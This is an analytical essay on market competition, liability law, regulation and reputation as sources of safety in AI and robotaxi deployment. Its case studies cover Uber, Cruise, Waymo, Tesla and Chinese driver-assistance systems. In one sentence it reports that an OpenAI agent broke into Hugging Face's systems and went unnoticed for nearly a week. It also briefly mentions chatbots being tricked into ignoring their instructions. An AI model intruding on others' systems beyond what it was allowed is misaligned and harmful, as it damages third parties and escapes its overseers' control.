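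A race to the bottom becomes less likely when early launchers keep less of their advantage. Commoditization tends to reduce that advantage, because customers who can switch to a near-identical system a month later have little reason to stay with the first one. One cause of premature release therefore weakens as the products converge.

But similar products may also share flaws, and in the table, related risks make a race more likely. If one system proves safe, the other probably is too, so an early launcher can expect to face a rival later, which makes its larger share worth more. It is unclear which effect is stronger in practice. In this example, if an early launcher kept only 60% of the market, neither developer would rush, however closely their risks were related.

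Lower profits also seem to discourage haste. When Choi and colleagues let competition cut profits, each developer became less eager to launch early. They report that in one case the range of conditions that count as a race to the bottom still grew. They define a race as both developers launching early when they would earn more if both waited. The range grew because lower profits made waiting the better joint choice more often, not because the developers launched early more often.

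With imperfect tests, the outcome depends on how likely the systems are to be unsafe. Suppose an early launcher keeps 75% of the market, and an unsafe launch again costs as much as a safe one earns. If the chance that a system is unsafe is between 50% and 60%, a race to the bottom can occur. Between 60% and about 73%, the opposite can happen, which Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry. The developers would earn more if both launched and learned from the result, but one or both wait to see what happens to the other. Above 73%, neither launches early, which is also best for them jointly, so competition causes no distortion. These results concern the developers' profits, but if the possible harm is large enough, the public is better off when neither launches early. Insufficient entry may therefore be good for everyone else.

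Choi and colleagues also work out how much of the harm a developer should pay for. Let $D$ be the total harm from an unsafe system and $C$ the amount customers gain from a safe one for each unit of the developer's profit. A single developer will launch when it is best for society if its liability is

$$L = \frac{D}{1+C}.$$

If customers gain three times as much as the developer, the developer receives a quarter of the total benefit and should pay for a quarter of the harm. Paying for all of it would make the developer too cautious, because it would receive only part of the benefit from a success but pay for all the harm from a failure. With two developers, the same rule aligns their joint interest with society's, but each may still rush to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues suggest preventing this by reducing the advantage of launching first, or by direct regulation if that isn't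 enough.

One of their suggestions for reducing it is public support for open-weight models, which give customers a cheaper alternative to the leader's system. But their model relies on developers withdrawing unsafe systems, and developers can't withdraw open-weight models.

### Scale, business buyers and the "race to the top"

Growth gives firms a reason to be careful even if their margins are thin, because a firm that serves more people pays for more accidents. If doubling a firm's safety training halves its rate of avoidable accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm will do about 3.2 times as much safety training when the market grows tenfold. Each use then becomes about 68% less likely to cause an avoidable accident, but the total number of these accidents still rises to about 3.2 times its previous level.

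Commoditization divides the larger market among more sellers, which reduces each one's gain from safety, but the market's growth can easily outweigh that reduction. If a market starts with two firms whose products are close substitutes and then grows tenfold, the number of firms must reach about 44 before each one's gain from safety falls back to its starting level.

Business customers are also harder to fool than the public. They buy repeatedly, can test a model before committing, and suffer the loss themselves when it misbehaves in front of their own customers. In Tsoy's account, this is why they pay more for a safer model. But many of them are really paying for reliability. A bank doesn't want its chatbot to invent interest rates, and it may care much less whether the same model helps a stranger write malicious software. The two concerns overlap, since a chatbot that outsiders can trick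 into ignoring its instructions endangers both the bank and other people. However, the bank's demand for reliability won't prevent harms unrelated to its business.

Anthropic's leaders have made a more ambitious argument, that a careful company can start a "race to the top". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the idea was to push other companies to do the right thing by setting an example. He said that Anthropic's early investment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, attracted researchers, and that other companies then took it up too. Anthropic lost a hiring advantage, but Amodei thought this was good for the field.

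Skeptics can answer that rivals copy practices that are cheap or help them recruit, but not ones that slow them down. Anthropic has since loosened some of its safety commitments. Choi and colleagues quote Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from the company in February 2026 and wrote that its staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

The argument can still hold if no company is immune to such pressure, as long as careful companies win something their rivals also want, such as staff, customers or the trust of officials. Commoditization could even help, because when products are otherwise alike, safety is one of the few ways left to stand out. But buyers would need to tell which companies are safer, and copying a rival's published safety policy is much easier than doing the work behind it.

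## The view that law, more than reputation, produces caution

A robotaxi firm that tests its cars for two years before carrying a passenger may be protecting its reputation or waiting for a permit. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because a new technology tends to attract reporters and regulators at about the same time.

On the third view, early deployers were cautious mainly because they needed permits and could be sued. An early deployer also has reason to behave well while politicians are still deciding how strictly to regulate its industry. That incentive can fade once they have written the rules, or once the firm concludes that they never will. On this view, commoditization is dangerous mainly if the law fails to keep up, for example because later entrants need no permit or own too little to be worth suing.

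If this view is right, safety should change when the rules or their enforcement change, even if profit margins stay the same, and it should survive a price war if the rules stay in force.

### How a minimum standard lowers the premium

Shapiro's formula for the price premium already accounts for the effect of law. A firm that cheats its customers can cut its costs only to those of the worst product anyone may sell, and a minimum standard raises those costs. Cheating then saves less, so a smaller premium is enough to prevent it.

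Take the market in which buyers miss nine lapses in ten. Careful production costs 10 a unit, the cheapest lawful product costs 6, and the price has to be at least 12.00 to keep a firm careful. If regulators now require inspections that raise the cost of the cheapest lawful product to 9, the required price becomes

$$10 + 0.5 \times (10 - 9) = 10.50.$$

Before the change, a firm selling at 10.50 did far better by cheating, but the same price is now just high enough to keep it careful. By the rough count used earlier, the number of sellers the market can support before carelessness becomes more profitable rises from four to nineteen. A strict enough standard can therefore offset a good deal of commoditization.

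Shapiro notes that standards also hurt some buyers. Anyone content with the version that cost 6 must now pay at least 9 or go without. Other buyers gain, such as someone who would pay 11 for a careful product but not 12. Shapiro shows that the best standard always excludes something that a few buyers would have preferred, so a standard that excludes nothing that buyers want is too low.

Firms with good reputations lose too. In the example, their premium falls from 2.00 to 0.50 a unit, which removes three-quarters of their reputation's value. An established firm could therefore oppose a stricter standard that it already exceeds. The standard helps newcomers in this model, although people more often suspect established firms of welcoming rules that keep newcomers out. An unknown firm has to sell at the price of the cheapest lawful product until buyers trust it, and the stricter standard cuts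 its loss on each of those sales from 4 to 1. However, the model leaves out license fees and compliance departments, which cost a small firm more per unit than a large one.

It also assumes that nobody breaks the standard. If inspectors check only the large firms, a small one can still produce at 6, which gives it the kind of advantage that Jagadeesan and colleagues gave their entrant. But if inspectors check every firm, a standard protects pedestrians as well as passengers, which a price premium can't be relied on to do.

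Law can also make reputation work better. If an accident-reporting rule let buyers learn of half of all lapses instead of a tenth, the required price would fall from 12.00 to 10.40. That is slightly lower than under the stricter standard, and no product would be banned. With both rules, the required price would be 10.10. Some of the caution that people credit to reputation may therefore depend on laws that make failures public.

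### When the damages exceed what a firm owns

Lawsuits come after the harm, so they deter only firms that could pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm treats any judgment larger than its assets as if it were equal to its assets. The amount by which the judgment exceeds those assets is the liability gap.

Suppose a firm worth \$1 billion sells a product that has a 1% chance each year of causing \$50 billion of harm. The expected harm is \$500 million a year, but the firm can't lose more than its \$1 billion, so its own expected loss is only \$10 million a year. It will sell the product for any profit above that. If a safeguard costs \$8 million a year and halves the risk, it would reduce the expected harm by \$250 million a year but the firm's expected loss by only \$5 million, so the firm won't buy it.

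The firm's choice can depend on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires the \$8 million safeguard, the firm will install it to avoid the whole \$10 million expected loss. Shavell shows that the gap generally weakens care less under negligence. But negligence wouldn't lead the firm to install a safeguard that cost \$20 million, more than the expected loss. Negligence also doesn't stop firms from selling a product that is too dangerous even when they are careful, because a careful firm pays nothing.

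Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that American courts already have a framework for harm done by AI models, the law on ultrahazardous activities. Under that law, whose textbook example is blasting, taking care is no defense, so developers would be liable even for harm from risks that no precaution can remove. But by Shavell's result, strict liability alone may give a developer less reason to be careful than negligence would if the harm it could cause far exceeds its assets.

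Commoditization widens the gap between the harm a firm can cause and the damages it can pay. If forty firms worth \$25 million each replace a billion-dollar firm, and any of them could cause the same \$50 billion disaster, the firm responsible would pay at most 0.05% of the harm. Thin margins have a similar effect, because much of a firm's value is the profit investors expect it to earn. Liability therefore has the same weakness as reputation, since both depend on the firm having something to lose.

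Even the largest AI developers may have too little. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposes pauses and bans on AI development, imagined a cyberattack that used an Anthropic model and did \$5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth about \$800 billion, so a judgment for that sum would bankrupt it several times over. Ball concluded that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such catastrophes if doing so is costly today. (Ball (2026), in *That Untravell'd World*, later announced a move to OpenAI to work on policy.)

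Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes this remark and replies that the incentive exists but is too small. Baker assumes that half of the company's value would vanish as soon as it got into serious trouble, which leaves it \$400 billion to lose. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 10,000, removing the risk is worth \$500 million to society and \$40 million to the company, or 8% as much. The gap in safety spending is smaller because the first precautions achieve the most. In Baker's model the company spends \$13.3 million, while society would want it to spend \$35.2 million. The company's spending cuts the expected harm to society from \$500 million to about \$122 million, compared with \$8.7 million at the level society would want. Baker invented the probability and the returns to safety spending, but the example shows how a company can remove most of a danger and still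 leave about fourteen times as much of it as society would want.

Shavell considered several remedies and thought that a combination would probably work best. One is to make firms buy liability insurance. This works well if insurers can see how careful a firm is and charge accordingly, but otherwise it can backfire. An electric utility worth \$200 million that has to insure its nuclear plant for \$1 billion may cut back on inspections that its insurer can't observe. Without insurance, it would at least have its own \$200 million at stake. AI looks closer to the case where insurance backfires for now, since nobody can yet reliably measure how dangerous a model is. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that private insurers can't absorb catastrophic AI losses that strike many clients at once, and suggests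 that the US government prepare to cover them.

Another remedy is to admit only firms with enough assets. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant whose accidents could cost several million dollars but are so rare that the expected loss is about \$100,000. A rule requiring \$2 million in assets would exclude a firm that would willingly pay the \$100,000. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) returns to this drawback. In a commoditizing market, such a rule could keep out many entrants, including careful ones.

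The effect of safety regulation does not depend on a firm's assets, but it is limited by what the regulator knows. Firms that follow the rules also don't pay for the harm that remains, so they still have too much incentive to sell dangerous products. Criminal penalties can deter managers whose company has nothing left to lose, but they are costly to impose.

### When an industry polices itself

If the public judges an industry as a whole, its members have a reason to watch each other. Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) models how a group gains and keeps a good reputation. The group's reputation would not matter if outsiders could see each member's full record, and members would gain nothing by behaving well if outsiders could see none of it. Usually outsiders see part of the record and judge the rest by the group's reputation. Members of a trusted group therefore have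 good business to protect, while members of a distrusted group gain little by behaving well because they meet suspicion even with a clean record. Both trust and distrust tend to last, and newcomers can suffer for the conduct of members who left long ago.

The conduct of early deployers therefore affects the whole later market. Buyers know little about the fortieth firm, so they judge it by its industry. A scandal in the first years could leave later firms with little reason to be careful. A good early record is worth protecting, but, as with the toy makers, no single entrant has much reason to do so.

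American nuclear operators found a way around this problem. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year. Its inspection teams, which include engineers on loan from other plants, visit each plant roughly every two years. The institute keeps its ratings from the public but shares them with the heads of the other companies, so a poor rating embarrasses an executive in front of his peers. It can also raise the plant's insurance premium. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the operators believed that another bad accident at any plant could put them all out of business.

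American plants became much safer over the following decades, but federal rules also became stricter, so it is hard to say how much the institute contributed. Rees gives it a great deal of credit, but his history also shows how much it needed the regulator. For years it pressed the Philadelphia Electric Company about poor management at the Peach Bottom plant, with little effect until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty.

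The scheme had unusual advantages. There were only a few dozen operators, each with billions of dollars tied up in plants it could not move, and none could close and reopen under another name. Most were local monopolies, so they could share information freely and often recover the cost of safety through regulated prices. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute if an accident at another operator's plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers.

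Easy entry would remove most of these advantages. A newcomer can benefit from the industry's good name without joining the scheme, and the members, who pay for inspections, then have to compete with it on price. Rivals may also refuse to let each other's engineers inspect them. Mutual inspection is therefore more likely to survive commoditization if a license depends on it.

From the late 1990s, about half of American nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power on competitive markets. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety did not get worse after these sales and improved on some measures. The regulator and the institute still covered every reactor, which fits the view that law matters most. But a reactor that shuts down earns nothing, so the new owners also had a commercial reason to avoid problems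 that could force a shutdown.

### Three safeguards that may each be too weak for AI

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that market forces, liability and regulation might all be too weak to keep AI developers careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote it before AI developers had much of a market to compete for.

Buyers can't judge the safety of a complex AI model any more than passengers can check an aircraft's software, and even experts find it hard to explain why a neural network made a particular decision. It was also unclear who would be liable when an autonomous system harmed the public. Governments can use facial recognition to suppress political speech, but without liability or rules, a developer that builds in safeguards pays for them itself while most of the benefit goes to other people. Microsoft therefore asked for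 regulation that would require every company to invest in safeguards.

Askell and colleagues concluded that AI companies face a collective action problem, because many would prefer to be more careful if they could count on their rivals to do the same. Cooperation is easier if widespread carelessness would hurt every company badly, as nuclear operators expected it would in their industry. It is also easier if a company gains little by being careless while others are careful, and commoditization may reduce that gain. But cooperation also requires trust, which is harder to build among forty companies than among three.

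They also qualified the assumption, common to most of the models described so far, that companies care only about profit. They used it as a worst case but did not find it plausible, because the people who run, fund and staff AI companies care what their products do. They warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit could make that true. Some early caution may therefore have little to do with law or reputation, and it could weaken as more companies without such people enter the market.

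### Replies from those who trust markets more

Laws often lag behind the technology they govern. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, discusses Ball's point that legal categories such as "surveillance" no longer match what AI can do, such as analyzing commercially available data about millions of people. A reader of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, argued that governments act on such risks only after a catastrophe. If so, the law is weakest in a technology's first years, and early deployers' caution in that period must come largely from something else or from the expectation of future rules. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, proposes shortening this delay by having US states protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

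Regulators can also end up serving the firms they oversee. Stout examines a proposal for licensed private organizations to verify that AI systems meet government safety goals. Developers would pay these verifiers, much as bond issuers pay rating agencies, so a verifier may hesitate to fail a client it wants to keep. Competition could make this worse if developers shop around for the most lenient verifier. Regulators that serve leading firms can also make rules too strict. Another of Ball's readers suspected that even modest regulation would suit leading developers, because it could outlaw the cheaper open-weight models that compete with them.

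A company can lose customers over conduct that no law forbids, and it can lose them the day after an embarrassing failure, while a court case may take years. One reader of Ball's newsletter argued that developers with a credible record of safety should be able to borrow more cheaply and get better insurance terms, and that this pressure improves their management more efficiently than a statute could. But investors and insurers would have to know which developers are safer, and sometimes a developer does not know what its own systems have done. When an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible, according to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites. By then Hugging Face had called the FBI.

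## Robotaxis: does caution last beyond the first visible years?

Robotaxis are not a commodity yet. In the United States only a few firms carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, rich parent companies fund their expansion, and no price war has pushed fares down to cost. The industry therefore offers evidence about how growth and new rivals affect an early deployer's caution, but little about the effect of thin margins. The closest case for thin margins is China, where carmakers began giving away driver-assistance systems in 2025.

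Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has grown quickly. It drove about 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). By 2026 it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. In September 2026, its busiest month in California, it completed about 1.53 million driverless rides there (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, so the service can be expensive to run even without a price war.

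### The death in Tempe and Uber's exit

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

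Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It relied on the operator behind the wheel, who was watching a video on a phone. In late 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no safety manager.

All of this happened in the years when an early deployer should be most careful, with reporters following every test. Uber was trying to catch up with Waymo, and its worry about falling behind seems to have outweighed its incentive to protect its reputation. California revoked the registration of Uber's test cars in December 2016 because the company refused to apply for a \$150 permit, so Uber sent the cars to Arizona, which had few rules and whose governor welcomed them. The NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash.

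Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests there eight days after the death. Uber had already stopped testing everywhere, and it resumed on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December. It settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the death, and prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, although the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Toyota, its supplier Denso and the Japanese investment group SoftBank still invested \$1 billion in the self-driving unit in April 2019, at a valuation of \$7.25 billion.

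Uber sold its self-driving unit to a rival developer, Aurora, in December 2020. Teoh and colleagues write that the Tempe crash and a later one involving the robotaxi company Cruise were enough to reduce public confidence and shut the programs down. But Uber's program continued for almost three years after the Tempe crash and attracted new investment in that time. By late 2020 Uber was also trying to reduce its losses during the pandemic, and the self-driving unit was one of the larger sources of those losses. The crash probably weakened the program, but it's hard to say that the crash ended it.

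Uber's customers had little to do with any of this, since most rode with human drivers and Herzberg was not a customer.

### Cruise loses its permit, then its owner

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, is a clearer case because events moved faster. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2 a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

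Cruise staff met regulators the next day and played them a video of the crash, but nobody mentioned the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing that part, and that the staff had meant to show the video without describing the dragging. The lawyers found no proof of a plan to deceive, but they described poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. Cruise's first written report to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also left out the dragging.

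California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing danger to the public and information Cruise had failed to disclose. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

The formal penalties were small. Cruise paid \$112,500 to California's utilities commission, \$1.5 million to NHTSA, and a \$500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report, a total of about \$2.1 million. It reportedly paid the injured woman several times as much. Together, these payments were less than 0.2% of the more than \$10 billion GM had spent on Cruise since 2016. The permit suspension cost far more, because without the permit Cruise had no driverless business in its main market.

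Cruise's service closed before riders could leave it over the crash. Some might have stayed, since it did not put passengers at risk.

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi program in December 2024, fourteen months after the crash, and expected to save more than \$1 billion a year. It blamed the time and money needed to expand, and an increasingly competitive market. Competition therefore did contribute to Cruise's end, because GM decided that catching up with Waymo was not worth the money after Cruise had lost a year to the suspension. The two sides of the argument about competition would predict that riders would move to a more careful firm or that Cruise would cut corners to match a cheaper one, but neither happened.

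Waymo's presence in San Francisco may also have made it easier for California to suspend Cruise, because residents could still ride in a driverless car. Suspending the only firm in the city would have ended the service. A second or third seller can therefore support caution even if customers notice nothing, and this effect doesn't depend on prices.

It is still unclear whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023, but they could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise did not publish the necessary mileage. Cruise may have had an average or even good overall safety record and still collapsed because of how it handled one crash.

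### Waymo's crash record after 271 million miles

Waymo publishes its mileage, so its record is the best test of whether a company stays cautious as it grows. By June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas.

Waymo's own safety researchers compare the crash reports the company must file with NHTSA with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same counties. They leave out freeways and weight the human rate towards the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of those are never reported to the police. They count every crash, regardless of fault.

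Waymo publishes rates and percentage reductions, from which the approximate counts below follow. The 95% intervals treat the human rate as exactly known.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

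These differences are large, and chance can't explain them. But Waymo employees did the analysis and chose the comparison. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method, and outsiders can download the crash lists and check them against federal records.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, used a different method. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% fewer, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40 for the ratio between the rates. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The gap varied a lot by city. Waymo's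 crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 3% higher than that of human drivers, on very few miles.

Insurance claims, which don't depend on how anyone interprets crash reports, show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. The reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% and 90%, when compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features.

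All three comparisons favor Waymo in ways that are hard to correct for. Human averages include drunk and distracted drivers. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Even in the independent study, the researchers had to use mileage data from Waymo. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers but added "on a limited scale".

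The trend in Waymo's crash rate is better evidence of whether caution lasts than its level. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an early comparison that found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 7.1 million miles. The figure is now 82% over 38 times the distance. The human benchmarks changed a little in between, but these results don't suggest that Waymo's cars became more dangerous as the fleet grew. This is good evidence that an early deployer doesn't relax as soon as it is established, at least while it is still expanding, famous and asking new cities for permission.

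Fatal crashes are too rare to judge separately. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would be expected to have about six in 271 million miles, and Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes.

### Lapses that a crash record misses

None of these figures include a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. In the US, drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, 2025, in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus would set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on December 10.

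A robotaxi recall usually means new software, and Waymo had finished installing it on November 17, before it filed the recall report. Waymo believed the fix was enough and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Eight weeks after the fix, a Waymo car passed another school bus in Austin. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly, then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop. The safeguard that Waymo had added for doubtful cases led to the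 violation, so new software for the car might not have prevented it.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether the company's fix for school bus violations was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six.

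A query does not establish that the fix failed. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential and that Waymo told reporters it had received no citations since March. Waymo's cars also drove far more miles after the fix than in the months before it, so the rate per mile may have fallen even though most incidents came later. But a recall is supposed to remove a defect, and this one evidently did not fully remove it.

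Waymo's freeway driving followed a similar course. Earlier in 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars might enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed, and it restricted freeway driving until it had a remedy, according to its NHTSA filing. It later returned to freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents with closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, though none caused a collision or injury. Another car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

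California barred Waymo from its freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then withdrew from freeways in every other market, although the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for failing to obey police hand signals. Each recall appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and Waymo had a fix for only one of the two problems.

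Waymo's record includes careful decisions as well as some that could be read as fading caution. It returned to freeways before its cars could reliably recognize a closed lane, while, according to reports in October, it was planning to quintuple its fleet to 20,000. But when its cars proved liable to drive into floodwater, Waymo tightened its weather limits by April 20, 2026, according to an NHTSA notice. That was more than two weeks before it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Cruise's fate had already shown how damaging silence could be, and when a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day.

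More miles and new kinds of road expose faults that a smaller service would never encounter, so a growing number of incidents doesn't by itself show that a firm has become careless. The freeway case looks worse than the others because Waymo already knew about the problem.

### Zoox asked first, Tesla did not

Zoox, which Amazon owns, and Tesla both want to carry passengers in cars built without a steering wheel or pedals. Federal safety standards are written for cars that have some of these controls. Zoox asked NHTSA for an exemption and received approval for limited commercial service in July 2026. Tesla instead certified that its Cybercab met the standards, and in September NHTSA began investigating how it certified up to 1,000 of the cars, according to Stan (2026), *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*.

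Self-certification is standard practice for American carmakers, and NHTSA checks afterwards. The dispute is over whether it works for a car that lacks controls the standards mention. NHTSA has already proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars that only a computer can drive, so Tesla may have moved ahead of a rule that was about to change.

Zoox certified its own vehicle in 2022, much as Tesla has now done, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The agency closed it in 2025 when it gave Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides. Zoox, the more cautious entrant, apparently learned its caution from a regulator. This fits the view that caution comes from law better than the view that it comes from reputation.

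Tesla's shares fell about 6% on the day news of the investigation spread, but a disappointing Cybercab update came out at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the fall was a penalty for how Tesla had certified the car.

Tesla's crash record is much harder to judge than Waymo's. Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to intervene. By January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA but kept most of the details confidential. In July 2026 it said that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without an employee on board and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*), but Waymo's cars cover that distance in about sixteen hours.

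Even if "notable" includes every crash that a person would report to the police, 380,000 miles is too few to prove much. At the human rate that Teoh and colleagues found, an average driver would have about 1.5 such crashes over that distance, with about a one-in-five chance of having none. Tesla would need roughly 740,000 miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse than average.

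The small number of miles may be a sign of caution. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted in July 2025 that the service might reach half of the US population by the end of that year. A reckless company with Tesla's factories could have put thousands of unsupervised cars on the road. Tesla may have held back because it feared a fatal crash, its software wasn't good enough, or it expected regulators to object. These reasons overlap, since unready software would not stop a company that didn't care about crashes.

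Both newcomers also have a great deal to lose. Tesla's share price depends heavily on hopes for self-driving, and Amazon has a famous name and enough money to pay large court judgments. Their conduct therefore can't show how an unknown fortieth firm would behave if it could close and reopen under another name.

### China's price war over driver assistance

In February 2025 BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, announced that it would add its driver-assistance system, God's Eye, at no extra charge to most of its range, including a hatchback that cost about \$9,600. Tesla was then charging Chinese buyers roughly \$8,800 for its more ambitious system. Geely, Chery and other carmakers soon made offers similar to BYD's. These systems steer, brake and change lanes on some roads, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible.

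The carmakers were already in a price war, with profits across the Chinese industry at around 4% of sales, so a risky feature was becoming a commodity while margins were thin. To fit its system into cheap cars, BYD used a basic version that relied on cameras and radar and had no lidar, the laser sensor that measures distance directly.

On March 29, 2025, a basic-version Xiaomi SU7, which has no lidar, was traveling at 116 kilometers an hour on an expressway in Anhui province with its driver-assistance system on. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. The system warned the driver and began to slow the car, and the driver took over, but about two seconds later the car hit a concrete barrier at around 97 kilometers an hour. Three university students died.

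This crash exposed a risk just as carmakers were about to spread it to millions of cheaper cars. The price war was not to blame, because Xiaomi had already been selling the SU7 for a year and BYD had made its announcement only seven weeks before the crash.

The three deaths were reported all over China, but investors and buyers reacted only briefly, and Xiaomi's sales suffered little lasting damage. Its shares fell more than 5% in a day, but when it opened orders for its next model in June, it received about 289,000 in the first hour. Buyers may have blamed the driver or the roadworks, or they may simply have liked the car.

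The government reacted more firmly. In April the industry ministry called in about 60 carmakers' representatives and told them to stop advertising "autonomous" or "smart" driving, to stop testing unfinished features on customers, and to seek approval before sending out certain software updates. In September Xiaomi recalled almost 117,000 SU7s to improve how the system recognized and warned of hazards. The same month the ministry published a draft of a mandatory safety standard for these systems, to take effect in 2027. Under that timetable, cars sold in 2026 don't have to meet the standard, so buyers still depend on the advertising rules, the approval of updates and the carmakers' own care.

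One sign that competition can favor safety is BYD's promise in July 2025 to pay for losses caused by its automatic parking, so that owners would not have to claim on their own insurance. A carmaker with a poor system could not afford this offer, which makes it more convincing than an advertisement. But parking accidents are frequent, happen at low speed and cost little, and BYD made no such promise about driving at 116 kilometers an hour.

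### Who punishes carelessness, and how anyone would notice it

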